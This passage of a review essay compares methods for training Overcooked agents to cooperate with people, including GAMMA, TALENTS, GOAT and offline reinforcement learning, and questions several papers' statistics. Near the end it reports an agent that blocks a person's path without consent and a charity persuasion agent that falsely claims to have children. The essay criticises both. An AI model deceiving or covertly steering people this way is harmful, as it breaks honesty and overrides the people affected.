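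One of the simulated pools came from CoMeDi, a method that trains agents to score well with copies of themselves and badly with each other, so that each develops a different convention. "Directly" in the table means the cooperator trained with the pool itself, or with a clone of the human players, as in PPO-BC.

| Source of training partners | Counter Circuit: directly | Counter Circuit: GAMMA | Multi-strategy Counter: directly | Multi-strategy Counter: GAMMA |
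|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCP pool | 26.2 | 57.9 | 34.4 | 65.4 |
| CoMeDi pool | 56.9 | 72.2 | 27.1 | 34.7 |
| MEP pool | 76.2 | 81.1 | 64.0 | 88.3 |
| Human recordings | 53.5 | 59.7 | 85.3 | 77.5 |
| MEP pool and human recordings (human-adaptive) | – | 91.1 | – | 93.1 |

With simulated pools, GAMMA's average was higher in all six comparisons. The cooperator learned from the same underlying agents with or without GAMMA, so the gain comes from how GAMMA uses them. On Multi-strategy Counter, GAMMA raised the MEP score by 38%, from 64 to 88, or a little more than one extra soup per game. On Counter Circuit, the MEP gain was only five points and not significant (p = 0.64).

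With human recordings alone, GAMMA gained six points over the single clone on Counter Circuit but lost eight on the other layout, Multi-strategy Counter. The loss was not significant (p = 0.07), and people still rated the GAMMA agent's coordination more favorably there. Liang and colleagues say that the small amount of human data limits a generative model trained from scratch.

The human-adaptive version had the highest average on both layouts. The paper gives its lead over the best competing methods as 60% and 43%, but the scores above don't support those figures. On Counter Circuit, its lead over MEP, the best method without GAMMA, is 20%. On Multi-strategy Counter, the best such method was PPO-BC, and the lead over it is 9%, which is not significant (p = 0.43). The 60% matches the lead over CoMeDi, the second-best competitor on Counter Circuit.

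The human-adaptive version also beat GAMMA with the MEP pool alone, by ten points and five points, so the human recordings seem to have helped. The study can't show whether the gain came from the fine-tuning or from the shifted bell curve, because no agent used only one of them.

The reported p-values go as low as $10^{-69}$, which a single score from each of 80 people could not produce with differences of this size. The tests probably treated many measurements from the same person as independent. The large gains, such as the doubling of FCP's score on Counter Circuit, would likely remain significant under a stricter analysis, but the smaller ones might not.

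People's comments fit the idea that training with a wider range of partners makes an agent steadier. They described the plain FCP agent as inconsistent and often in the way, and the GAMMA-trained version as logical and more deliberate. One person started leaving onions on the counter to save trips and noticed the agent start doing the same. Liang and colleagues suggest that the baseline agents became erratic when people led them into situations their training had not covered.

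### A pool without tomato cooks

CoMeDi's results on Multi-strategy Counter show that GAMMA can't supply a strategy missing from the games it learns from. When an onion cook and a tomato cook play together, they can fill the pots with mixtures that neither can use. CoMeDi's training discourages pools in which two agents can reach such a dead end, and the agents in the pool it produced never used tomatoes. GAMMA then learned from games with no tomato soup, and its partners never made any. Adding GAMMA raised CoMeDi's score with people only from 27 to 35.

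Yu and colleagues found this gap in their FCP pool on Distant Tomato and filled it by rewarding some partners for picking up tomatoes. GAMMA has no comparable remedy because it can only blend the styles in its recordings. Even a small set of human games might help if a few of the recorded players cooked tomatoes.

### Working out the partner's style during a game

GAMMA's cooperator never sees $z$, so it must infer its partner's style from its memory of the current game. Liang and colleagues also tried giving it $z$ directly, so that in a real game the encoder could estimate and supply the person's $z$. This cooperator learned faster at first, but its score fell with further training, apparently because it came to depend too closely on the encoder's output.

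*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describes an agent called TALENTS. Like the agent in *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration*, it sorts partners into types and compares a person's actions with what each type would do. TALENTS learns a space of styles from simulated games, much as GAMMA does, and the types are clusters in that space. In training, the cooperator receives its partner's cluster as an extra input.

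In a real game, each cluster $c$ has a weight $w_c$ that changes at every step. The update has two parts:

$$\tilde w_c \propto w_c\; p_\theta(a\mid z_c,s)^{\eta}, \qquad w_c \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\tilde w_c+\frac{\alpha}{K},$$

where $a$ is the person's action, $z_c$ is the cluster's typical style, $\eta$ sets how fast the weights react, and $K$ is the number of clusters. The second part gives every cluster a small share of the total, which matters when people change their minds. Take two clusters and $\eta=1$, and suppose that each action is three times as likely under one as under the other. After 100 actions that fit the first cluster, the odds without sharing are $3^{100}$ to 1, and it takes another 100 actions of the opposite kind to undo them. With $\alpha=0.02$, the weaker cluster never falls below 1%, and about five actions are enough to reverse the ranking.

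The researchers compared TALENTS, GAMMA and a plain best response to the partner pool, using three pools on each of four layouts. The test partners were 12 simulated cooks with hidden preferences. TALENTS outscored GAMMA in 11 of the 12 comparisons, and GAMMA outscored the plain best response in eight. Three of GAMMA's four losses to the plain best response were on a version of Forced Coordination, where TALENTS also lost to it with all three pools. Neither cook can score alone on that layout, so an incompetent generated partner gives the agent almost no reward to learn from.

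In a study with 119 people, TALENTS scored significantly higher than both GAMMA and the plain best response. The researchers removed inactive players, and the degrees of freedom suggest that the analysis included about 86 people. Since the style model was trained only on simulated agents, the result supports identifying a partner's type during the game but provides little evidence about styles learned from people.

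*CooT* tested GAMMA more harshly, training it with the official code and pairing it with the paper's own simulated partners. On Coordination Ring, GAMMA averaged 29.8 points, about the same as CooT's 29.6 in its first game with a new partner. CooT improved with further games on that layout, averaging 41.1 over the first ten. On Counter Circuit, GAMMA averaged 9.6 and CooT averaged 21.3.

These scores are much lower than those from the 80-person study, but the two tests differ. CooT's games last 200 steps instead of 400, which alone should roughly halve the scores. The partners follow fixed policies trained on hidden rewards, so unlike people they never adjust to the agent. CooT also learned from partners of this type, which gives it an advantage with others like them.

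MEP's results suggest that this test is a poor guide to performance with people. On Counter Circuit, MEP averaged 1.9 points with CooT's test partners. It scored 76 points with people on the same layout in Liang and colleagues' study, the best of the methods without GAMMA. GAMMA's low scores are therefore evidence that it copes badly with stubborn partners who have unusual preferences, but weak evidence about how it does with people. CooT's human study did not include GAMMA.

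### Searching for partners the cooperator handles badly

GAMMA chooses its training partners at random, so once the cooperator has mastered most styles, it spends most of its time with partners it can no longer learn from. Chaudhary and colleagues' method, GOAT (Generative Online Adversarial Training), searches for difficult partners by adding a third network, the adversary, which chooses each training partner's style and earns reward when the cooperator does badly.

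Adversarial training is difficult in a cooperative game because the surest way to make a team fail is sabotage. Earlier methods that trained partners to score badly with other agents sometimes produced a secret handshake, in which the partner made an odd move and stopped cooperating if its teammate did not give the expected reply. GOAT prevents this by freezing the decoder, so the adversary can only choose a $z$, and the decoder then plays in a style it learned from agents that were trying to make soup.

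Freezing the decoder isn't enough, though, since some of its styles are simply useless. When Chaudhary and colleagues rewarded the adversary for low scores alone, it settled on one region of the space, including a partner that stood still in a corner. They therefore reward it for regret, the difference between what the partner scores with its own copy and what it scores with the cooperator. Writing $\pi_A$ for the adversary and $\pi_P$ for the partner it selects, the objective is

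$$\min_{\pi_C}\,\max_{\pi_A}\; \mathbb{E}\big[J(\pi_P,\pi_P)-J(\pi_P,\pi_C)\big].$$

Suppose an idle partner scores 0 with its own copy and 20 with the cooperator, which does all the work. Its regret, the first score minus the second, is −20. A tomato cook that scores 160 with its own copy and 40 with the cooperator has a regret of 120. An adversary that minimizes the score with the cooperator picks the idle partner, while one that maximizes regret picks the tomato cook, from which the cooperator can learn far more.

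As the cooperator improves with one style of partner, its regret with that style shrinks and the adversary switches to another. Chaudhary and colleagues plotted the adversary's choices during training and found that they do shift from region to region. With a cloned human partner on Multi-strategy Counter, the cooperator trained on regret also outscored the one trained on low scores alone.

This definition of regret uses a partner's score with its own copy in place of the best score anyone could reach with that partner, and the two can be very different. Two cooks who only deliver soup score nothing together, because nobody fills the pots, but either could do very well with a teammate who fills them. The formula gives such a cook a negative regret however badly the cooperator handles it, so the adversary has no reason to choose it. Yu and colleagues' plots of human games showed that people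 do specialize like this. Training a separate best response to each partner would measure regret properly but take much more computation.

The frozen decoder also keeps the partners plausible only in the sense that they resemble its training data, which in Overcooked came from MEP agents. GOAT uses no human recordings, and its design does not ensure that people use the difficult styles it finds.

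Chaudhary and colleagues tested GOAT with 40 people on the same two layouts as the GAMMA study. Each person played one round with each of six agents: GOAT, GAMMA with an MEP pool, MEP, FCP, CoMeDi and PPO-BC. On Multi-strategy Counter, GOAT scored 38% higher than the previous best method, and its lead over each of the other five agents was significant. On Counter Circuit, it beat FCP, CoMeDi and PPO-BC but did not differ significantly from GAMMA or MEP.

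They suggest that the leading methods already score close to the maximum possible on Counter Circuit. This is doubtful because, in the earlier study, human-adaptive GAMMA scored ten points more on that layout than GAMMA with an MEP pool. The statistics raise the same concern as before, since one p-value is about $10^{-181}$, far too small for 40 people's scores. The 38% lead is still large enough to take seriously, though it comes from a single layout.

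The study left out human-adaptive GAMMA, so it doesn't show whether searching for difficult partners works better than favoring human-like ones. The two ideas are compatible, since an adversary could search a decoder fine-tuned on human games and be penalized for moving away from $\bar z$. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, which Liang co-wrote, doesn't settle the comparison either, because its human study includes neither GAMMA nor GOAT.

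### Putting the style into words

The numbers in GAMMA's $z$ have no labels, so a user can't describe a cook who keeps out of the way and have the decoder generate one. Trivedi and colleagues' inner-speech clones come closer to allowing this because their style variable starts as a sentence.

The researchers show the vision-language model short animations of recorded games, eight at a time, and ask it for phrases that distinguish each player's behavior from the others'. Another network, CLIP, converts each phrase into a vector $m$, and a variational autoencoder learns to produce such vectors during a game. A diffusion policy then generates the clone's actions by refining random noise step by step into an action that suits the current state and $m$.

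In the best Overcooked settings, the inner-speech clone generates a new $m$ every 50 to 200 steps, so it can change its approach partway through a game, as people do. GAMMA's partners, by contrast, keep one $z$ for the whole game. A researcher can also type a description to use as the clone's first $m$.

Trivedi and colleagues paired the clones with a human proxy for 100 games on each of three layouts. They also measured the Wasserstein distance between the clones' overall mix of actions and the recorded players' mix, which is zero when the two match.

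| Layout | Score: plain diffusion clone | Score: with inner speech | Distance from human actions: plain clone | Distance from human actions: with inner speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 115.8 | 151.8 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Coordination Ring | 113.0 | 121.0 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 215.8 | 227.6 | 0.14 | 0.10 |

In a variant where a clone could also use the other cook's inner speech, the score on Coordination Ring rose to 128.6 and the distance fell to 0.03. The scores on the other two layouts changed little.

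Inner speech clearly made the clones better teammates for the proxy, but it is much less clear whether it made them more human-like. In Cramped Room, the score rose by 36 points while the mix of actions came no closer to that of the recorded players. A good stand-in for a person should score what a person would, and a higher score may only mean that the clone gets stuck less often. The mix of actions is also a crude check, because a clone could match it exactly while taking the actions in the wrong order. Neither measure tests whether the clones reproduce the differences between players, which is the main reason to have a style variable.

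It is also uncertain how much of the benefit comes from language. In a task where a robot arm pushes one box into line with another, the researchers replaced the inner speech with a random vector. The clone did worse than with real inner speech but still better than the plain clone, so some of the gain may come from having any extra signal, even a meaningless one.

The typed descriptions worked fairly well in the same robot task, where GPT-4o rated the match between description and behavior at about 4 out of 5. Trivedi and colleagues did not report the same test in Overcooked. They suggest that their clones could serve directly as training partners for a new agent, but they did not train such an agent.

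## Learning to influence a partner from recorded games alone

Nearly all the methods so far train the cooperator through many games with simulated partners. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent instead learns from a fixed set of recordings, and its first game is with a real person. Hong, Dragan and Levine (2023) applied this to Overcooked in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, using recorded games between pairs of people. They also wanted the agent to lead people to make fewer mistakes, for example by putting a plate where its partner will use it, whereas an agent trained with a model of human play mostly learns to work around those mistakes.

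### Valuing actions nobody tried

Each recorded step gives the state $s$, the action $a$ that one player took, the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$. The partner's move needs no separate entry, because $s'$ already shows its effect. From these steps, a network learns the expected total rewards $Q(s,a)$ by ordinary Q-learning, without the human term used in Hanabi. It moves each estimate toward

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

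The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99. During a game, the agent takes the action with the highest estimated return. Unlike a clone, it can choose a move that few recorded players made if that move led to high rewards.

The problem comes from the maximum in the update, which covers all six actions. The recorded player took only one of them, so the network's values for the other five are guesses. Suppose that these five actions are each worth 10 points and the guesses are typically off by 3 in either direction. The highest guess will average about 13.5, and the update passes this overestimate back to earlier states. An agent that could play would try the action, get less than it expected and correct the estimate, but an offline agent can't try it.

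Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, deals with this by adding a penalty to the training loss at each recorded step:

$$\alpha\Big(\log\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')} - Q(s,a)\Big).$$

The first term grows when any action has a high estimate, and the second offsets much of that growth for the action the player took. Estimates for untried actions therefore fall, while the recorded rewards keep estimates for actions the player took roughly stable. This is meant to make the estimated value of a policy a lower bound on its true value.

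The expression in brackets is also the behavior cloning loss for a policy that picks each action with probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$. CQL therefore combines Q-learning with imitation, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them.

This makes CQL hard on rare moves. Take a state with two actions, where recorded players chose the better one a fraction $f$ of the time, with $f$ below one half. If the targets stay fixed and the estimates for this state can move freely, training ranks the better action first only when its advantage exceeds

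$$\alpha\,\frac{1-2f}{4f(1-f)}.$$

A move that players made 10% of the time needs an advantage of $2.2\alpha$, and one they made 1% of the time needs $24.7\alpha$. With the KL penalty from the Diplomacy and Hanabi work, the figures are $2.2\lambda$ and $4.6\lambda$. These numbers are only a guide because a real network generalizes across similar states, but Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) also warn in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that such lower bounds tend to be too pessimistic.

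### A plan assembled from two games

Hong and colleagues' main example is a plan that nobody in the recordings carried out. Suppose a soup is ready, and the team earns 40 points if the human delivers it but only 20 if the agent does. The agent has no way to ask the human to take the soup to the counter.

In one recorded game, a player puts a plate on a counter near their partner for some unrelated reason, and nothing comes of it. In another, a plate happens to be lying near a player, who picks it up, fills it and delivers the soup. Q-learning can join the two, because the first fragment ends in much the same kind of state as the one where the second begins. (Researchers call this stitching.)

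Suppose delivery comes 15 steps after the plate is in place, and people use a nearby plate three times out of four. Counting only this soup, the state with the plate in place is worth $0.75 \times 40 \times 0.99^{15} \approx 25.8$ points. Passing the plate, which happens one step earlier, is worth about 25.5. If the agent could deliver the soup itself in 15 steps, that would be worth $20 \times 0.99^{15} \approx 17.2$, so it should pass the plate. Without the bonus for human delivery, passing the plate would be worth only 12.8, and the agent should deliver the soup itself.

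A clone would go on putting plates on counters about as often as the recorded players did, whatever the bonus.

The calculation assumes that people will treat the agent's plate as they treated the plates in the recordings, but they might not. A recorded player may have picked up a nearby plate because they had left it there themselves and meant to come back for it. The state does not include that intention, so the network would attribute the pickup to the plate's position instead of the player's earlier decision.

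### Ten people and two secret bonuses

For each layout, Hong and colleagues recorded 20 ordinary games of 1,200 steps, about an hour of play. They thought people played too sensibly in these games to provide the variety needed for stitching, so they added five games in which the player in the agent's role also got a small reward for moving ingredients to counters. The partner didn't know about this extra job, and the pair coordinated badly in new ways.

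The tests used versions of Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination with tomatoes as well as onions. Each layout had a new task in addition to the ordinary game. In Asymmetric Advantages, a soup earned double if the human delivered it. In Forced Coordination, a soup earned double if it contained only tomatoes. The researchers rescored the old recordings under these new rules, which the human testers did not know, and trained the agent on those scores.

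Ten people took part, and each method played 30 games of 400 steps per layout. The baselines were a clone of all the recordings and a clone of the ten highest-scoring games. Science News, in *AI learned how to sway humans by watching a cooperative cooking game*, also lists an agent trained in self-play and gives approximate scores:

| Task | Offline RL agent | Lead over the best baseline |
|---|---|---|
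| Human delivers | 220 | about 50% |
| Tomatoes only | 165 | about 100% |

These leads are large, but the two clones had little chance on the new tasks because they copied people who knew nothing about the bonuses. The ordinary game is a fairer comparison, and the offline agent won there too, by a smaller margin.

A higher score also doesn't show that the agent changed what people did, because it might simply have done its own share better. The evidence for influence is one illustrated game, in which the agent leaves a plate near its partner and the partner drops an onion to serve the soup. According to Science News, the researchers found no case in the recordings of one player passing a plate to another like this. Stefanos Nikolaidis, a roboticist who was not involved, told the magazine he wished the researchers had better documented the recorded behavior and how the agent changed people's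 play. A count of the soups the human delivered with each agent would have provided much of the evidence for such a change.

There is also no comparison between offline learning and training a best response to a cloned player, which would matter most for choosing a method. In this first study, Hong and colleagues treat the person's policy as fixed, and the agent changes only the situations the person meets. A best response to a clone can do that too. If the clone picks up nearby plates, training an agent with it by PPO, with the same bonus, would reward the agent for putting plates nearby. Nobody has shown that offline learning finds such strategies more reliably. Its clear advantage is that it needs neither a clone nor a simulator. This matters little in Overcooked, where the simulator is exact and free, but much more in a real kitchen, where trial and error with knives would be dangerous.

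### A partner who changes during the game

Passing a plate is useful whatever the partner is thinking, but blocking someone's way to the onions helps only while that person wants onions. Once they turn to the tomatoes, the agent should get back to work. An agent trained as a best response to a fixed clone gets no practice with such changes.

For their second study, Hong and colleagues added a latent variable $z$ for the partner's current strategy. Unlike the $z$ in GAMMA, it can change at every step. The encoder $f$ estimates it from the recent history $h_t$, and the decoder $d$ uses it to predict the partner's next action $b_t$. Training maximizes

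$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log d(b_t \mid z_t)\big] - D_{\text{KL}}\big(f(z_t \mid h_t)\,\|\,f(z_{t-1} \mid h_{t-1})\big).$$

The second term discourages sudden jumps in the estimate. The agent then learns $Q(s,a,z)$ with CQL, so the value of standing in front of the onions can depend on where the partner seems to be going.

The encoder takes only the last four states as input, which is 0.6 seconds of play at the usual speed. It can detect that someone is walking toward the onions, but it is much less likely to detect that this person has already ignored two hints.

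The researchers recorded another 20 games on each of two layouts with room for blocking, Counter Circuit and a more open Asymmetric Advantages. Tomato soups again earned double. This time the researchers told the player in the agent's role about the bonus and told the partner only that they were missing some information, so the recordings contained attempts at influence, some of them successful. The aim was for the agent to learn when to influence its partner, without having to invent influence itself.

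The same ten people tested four agents, each for 30 games per layout: a clone, plain offline RL, offline RL with a memory of recent states, and offline RL with $z$. The two agents that used recent states did much better than the two that didn't. The one with $z$ also beat the one with plain memory, although both had the same information. Hong and colleagues suspect that it is easier to learn what the partner is doing separately from how to respond. Science News reports an average gain of roughly 50% from inferring the partner's strategy. In one illustrated game, the agent blocks the onions until its partner turns to the tomatoes, then moves away.

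*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, which describes the TALENTS agent, criticizes this use of an encoder to read a partner, because its estimates can be poor for people who play unlike the training data. When the researchers swapped TALENTS's simulated partner for a different one halfway through a game, the agent adjusted, while a version less able to change its belief about the partner scored lower in the second half. Unlike the offline agent, TALENTS needs a simulator for training.

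### Recordings without a good strategy

Stitching can only use pieces that are in the recordings. Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Ask to Learn*, call this a fundamental limit of offline reinforcement learning and study how to relax it with few queries. In each query, the learner picks a situation it has too little information about, a collaborator chooses an action, and a simulator returns the result. The researchers work out how many queries the learner needs for problems small enough to list every state.

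Hong later turned to conversation, where good examples are scarcer. *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations* (Hong, Lin and colleagues, 2024) started from 1,017 recorded conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to donate up to $2 to a children's charity. Few of the persuaders were skilled, so a language model reviewed each finished conversation and suggested better lines. A second model, trained on the recordings, generated how the conversation might have continued from there. The agent then learned offline from both the original and the new conversations.

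With simulated donors, the agent raised an average of $0.85, compared with $0.64 for the best alternative. With 15 real people, it raised $0.57, compared with $0.52. Donations varied so much (the standard deviations were $0.75 and $0.62) that the $0.05 difference is not evidence that the agent did better. The method also reintroduces a simulated person, since a model wrote the replies to every improved line. That simulated person can have the same errors as a cloned cook, and the gap between the results with simulated and real donors is consistent with this.

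### Influence that wears off

Each game in the Overcooked tests lasted about a minute. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) tested how people respond to repeated pressure of the same kind. An autonomous car was programmed to try to slow down human drivers, for instance by merging in front of them. It planned each encounter as if drivers always react the same way. Forty-five people chose their responses online and ten drove a simulator, with 36 encounters per person.

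At first the car got people to yield. By the end, the online participants passed it significantly more often, and those in the simulator made more progress along the road. The simulator drivers had practised to an expert level beforehand, so better driving alone is unlikely to explain the change.

Sagheb and colleagues argue that Hong's method shares the car's weakness, although the car used game theory rather than offline reinforcement learning. Hong's $z$ tracks a person's strategy as it changes, but the method uses a fixed rule for how the strategy changes. A cook who has learned that the agent always blocks the onions may start going around it or fetching the onions early. Sagheb and colleagues' framework also tracks how the person's responses shift over repeated encounters. It kept its influence better than existing methods in a study with 11 people and a drone and another with 20 people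 and a simulated car. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026) builds on this framework for lane changes and adds a trade-off between influence and the driver's trust.

### Influence the partner did not agree to

Sagheb and colleagues define a robot's policy as influential if it changes what the person does and raises the robot's reward, whether or not the person benefits. In their driving experiment, people earned points for getting ahead, and the robot earned its reward by slowing them down.

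Hong, Dragan and Levine end their paper by noting that influence can help or harm people. An agent that knows more than its partner can act as a coach, but one that is wrong about what people value will push them toward the wrong thing. They cite recommender systems that waste people's time and increase polarization as examples. They propose making the agent properly uncertain about its objective, but leave this to future work.

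*Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) takes a step in that direction. Its robots steer people into situations where people's next action will show what they want. That should reduce the robots' mistakes about people's goals, though the robots are still influencing what people do.

Uncertainty about the goal would not have changed much in the kitchen, because the agent correctly treated tomato soup as worth double. Someone might still object to the method. Micah Carroll, who led the 2019 Overcooked study, told Science News that blocking a cook's path could count as coercion, and that people have no way to tell a system which kinds of influence they accept. A person might welcome an argument for tomatoes but resent being blocked. The reward counted only points for soup, so it included no penalty for how blocking affected the person. Hong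 and colleagues reported scores but not how people felt about the agent's influence. The experiment also gave the agent no honest alternative, since it could not tell the person about the bonus.

The problem remains when the agent can talk. In one sample conversation from the 2024 paper, the charity agent adapts to a reluctant parent by making an emotional appeal, in which it falsely claims to have children. The paper presents this as a success. Its ethics statement doesn't mention the lie, though it accepts that people could misuse superhuman persuasion and says the authors chose relatively benign tasks.

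Outside a game, influence can also change what a person wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models this formally, so that the same event can be good by the person's old preferences and bad by their new ones. It shows that existing training methods may then systematically reward questionable influence. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) describes a therapy robot that keeps to exercises a patient already finds comfortable, because those exercises keep the patient engaged. The patient may be content with such a robot, so asking people whether they liked their partner would not reveal the harm.

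## How much human data is needed and what it buys

Overcooked research uses little recorded human play. Even offline agents, which have nothing else to learn from, used only 20 to 25 games per layout. Most other methods share the dataset that Carroll and colleagues collected in 2019, which has about 15 three-minute games per layout, or roughly 45 minutes of play. The whole dataset took just under eight hours of human time, counting both players in each game.

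Strouse and colleagues paid the people who tested FCP an average of $10.74 for 31 minutes. At that rate, the whole 2019 dataset would cost about $160, not counting instructions and discarded games. The FCP test took 38 hours of play, so in Overcooked, testing an agent properly with people costs much more than recording enough play to train a clone.

The table compares what the methods need. Three recent ones use no recordings. Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC) trains one agent by self-play in a huge number of kitchens, and Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP) adds a partner pool. State blocking (Kang, Lee and colleagues, *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, 2026) trains an agent with partners that have learned to avoid certain situations.

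| Method | Recorded games per layout | Minutes of play | What else it needs | People in the first test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to one clone (PPO-BC) | 6–8 | 18–25 | hand-designed features | 60 |
| Best response to twenty clones | 14–16 on new layouts | about 45 | hand-designed features | none |
| Clone started from an expert | 20 in total, by a simulated person | 20 | layout generator | none |
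| Human-adaptive GAMMA | 15 long or 38 short | 45 or 38 | simulated partner pool | 80 |
| Offline reinforcement learning | 25 | 75 | recorded rewards, but no simulator | 10 |
| Human KL penalty | untested in Overcooked; about 236,000 games in Hanabi | 30 in driving | well-chosen penalty weight | 56 in Hanabi |
| Boltzmann policy distribution | 0 | 0 | known reward, assumed consistency | none |
| Hidden rewards (HSP) | 0 | 0 | event list with weights | 60 |
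| FCP | 0 | 0 | simulated partner pool | 114 |
| CEC | 0 | 0 | layout generator | 80 |
| CECP | 0 | 0 | layout generator, simulated partner pool | 73 |
| State blocking | 0 | 0 | penalty tuned for each layout | 40 |

The figure for twenty clones counts only the half of the games that Knott and colleagues used for training, and is based on the assumption that those games were as long as the 2019 games.

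### FCP against a clone-trained agent

Strouse and colleagues tested whether recordings are necessary by comparing FCP with their own version of PPO-BC. Each of the 114 participants played 20 one-minute games, four on each of the five original layouts, with the agents in random order. After every second game, they said which of their last two partners they preferred. They earned a bonus of ten cents per soup, which averaged $6.74, or about 3.4 soups per game across all the agents.

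Teams with FCP delivered the most soup on average and did at least as well as the others on every layout. FCP's lead over the clone-trained agent was significant after accounting for differences in participants' skill (t(1707) = 7.8, p < .001). The clone-trained agent beat self-play, as it had in 2019, but did not deliver significantly more soup than agents from a population of 32 that had trained with each other. The population that lost to the clone-trained agent in 2019 had only three members, which may be why it lost.

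People also preferred FCP to the clone-trained agent, but only just significantly (p = .047).

The clone in this study learned from only two or three games per layout, about ten minutes of play at the speed of the study's tests. That is a third as many actions as the 2019 clone had. Strouse and colleagues report 12,000 steps per layout, compared with 18,000 in 2019, but their figure counts each player's actions separately and the 2019 figure does not. They recorded five games of 1,200 steps per layout, which is 6,000 steps or 12,000 actions, while the 2019 dataset has about 36,000 actions. Both teams trained their clones on half of their games.

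The result is therefore good evidence that FCP beats an agent trained with a clone of this quality, but it does not show that FCP would beat an agent trained with a better clone.

### A harder layout gives a different answer

In their study of GAMMA, Liang and colleagues also compared the two approaches in play with people. On Multi-strategy Counter, the layout with two kinds of soup, PPO-BC scored highest of the existing methods. On Counter Circuit, it scored higher than FCP but lower than MEP.

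The studies disagree about Counter Circuit as well as the new layout. On Counter Circuit, FCP did at least as well as the clone-trained agent in the first study but scored half as much in the second.

The strength of the FCP agent probably explains part of the reversal. Strouse and colleagues trained FCP with 32 self-play agents and their snapshots, while Liang and colleagues used eight. In the original tests with a human proxy, cutting the pool from 32 agents to eight reduced deliveries from 10.6 to 9.1, a 14% drop that is too small to explain the reversal by itself. However, the original agent also trained for a billion steps, compared with 100 million in the later study, and the same agent played all five layouts, so it had some practice with different kitchens. Liang and colleagues also trained the agents that used human data for 150 million steps, 50% more than the others.

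Liang and colleagues also had more data for their clones, with about 40 minutes of recordings for each layout, several times more than the two or three games used to train the clone that lost to FCP.

Recordings may be more useful on some layouts than others. When there are two recipes and the wrong ingredient can ruin a soup, it helps to know which recipe people tend to choose. A few recorded games can show this directly, while a simulated pool may miss it, as CoMeDi's pool did when none of its agents cooked tomatoes. Strouse and colleagues had already warned that FCP might need an unrealistically large pool in more complex games, and that any method without human data could produce poor partners if people approach a task in ways its reward doesn't encourage.

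The comparison is also harder to interpret because people adapt. In Liang and colleagues' study, scores rose as participants played more games. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), which presents software for running such experiments, describes a study in which people gradually took over more deliveries from an AI partner while the team's score stayed the same. The score alone may therefore not show how much of the adjusting the person did. This probably matters most in a design like the 2019 study's, where each person kept the same kind of partner for all five layouts.

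### What forty minutes of recordings added

Comparing two versions of GAMMA gives a better estimate of what human data adds than comparing PPO-BC with FCP or MEP. Both versions start with the same MEP pool, and one also uses about 40 minutes of human play. PPO-BC differs from FCP and MEP in training method as well as data.

| Layout | GAMMA without recordings | GAMMA with recordings | Gain | Approximate standard error of the gain |
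|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | 81.1 | 91.1 | 10.0 | 3.6 |
| Multi-strategy Counter | 88.3 | 93.1 | 4.8 | 4.1 |

The first gain is worth half a soup per game, and the second is worth a quarter of a soup. The standard errors in the last column combine the published ones as if the scores were independent. These combined errors are probably too small, like the study's p-values, but they suggest that the first gain is real and that the second could easily be due to chance.

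GAMMA without recordings also scored slightly higher than PPO-BC on Multi-strategy Counter (88 against 85). PPO-BC beat the older methods on that layout, but this does not show that the layout requires human data.

The choice of simulated pool mattered more than the use of human recordings. On Counter Circuit, agents trained directly with the three simulated pools scored from 26 to 76 points, and PPO-BC fell in the middle. Whether human data seems to help can therefore depend on which of these agents a study compares with PPO-BC.

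### Why a cloned test partner favors clone-trained agents

Many papers test agents with a human proxy instead of running a human study. This test favors agents trained with a clone, and training the clone and the proxy on separate halves of the recordings removes only some of that advantage.

Think of each policy as a long list of action probabilities, one set for every state. Let $M$ be the policy that the cloning method would learn from unlimited games by the recorded players. The clone $C$ and the proxy $H$ differ from it only through the particular games in each half:

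$$C = M + e_C, \qquad H = M + e_H.$$

If $P$ is how people really play, then

$$C - H = e_C - e_H, \qquad C - P = (M - P) + e_C.$$

The term $M-P$ is the error from the cloning method itself. It is part of the difference between the clone and real people, but it cancels when researchers compare the clone with the proxy. Splitting the data therefore tests whether the agent depends on chance features of a few games, but cannot reveal errors shared by all clones made with this method.

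For example, a clone without memory blends the habits of players who specialize in different jobs, so an agent trained with it gets used to a partner who keeps changing jobs. The agent scores well with the proxy because the proxy also keeps changing jobs. A real person who sticks to one job could confuse the agent, while an FCP agent has practiced with partners whose habits are more consistent.

In the GAMMA study, the human-adaptive version of GAMMA had no great advantage over PPO-BC when playing with a human proxy, but it led by 38 points with real people on Counter Circuit. Liang and colleagues had expected PPO-BC to exploit the proxy, so they left agents trained on human data out of their main simulated comparison.

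The same bias makes one of FCP's results more impressive. In Strouse and colleagues' simulations, FCP beat the clone-trained agent even when the partner was the human proxy, which should have given the clone-trained agent an advantage.

FCP trains without human recordings, but its development did use some human data. Its designers chose the pool size after testing six sizes with the human proxy, so that setting depended on recordings, though this probably made little difference.

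A proxy can also be a poor test of an agent because it was trained on so little data. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* tests CECP with proxies trained on five games per layout, or three in Forced Coordination. That is 9 to 15 minutes of play, less than the original clones were trained on.

### Replacing recordings with many kitchens

Recordings from one kitchen are of limited use in another. If each new kitchen needed 25 minutes of play, pairs of people would have to play for about 42 hours to cover a hundred kitchens. FCP has a similar problem, because researchers usually train a new pool of partners for each kitchen.

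CEC avoids both costs by training a single agent across kitchens. Write $J(\pi_A,\pi_B;m)$ for the expected score of two policies in kitchen $m$. The agent maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_m\big[J(\pi,\pi;m)\big],$$

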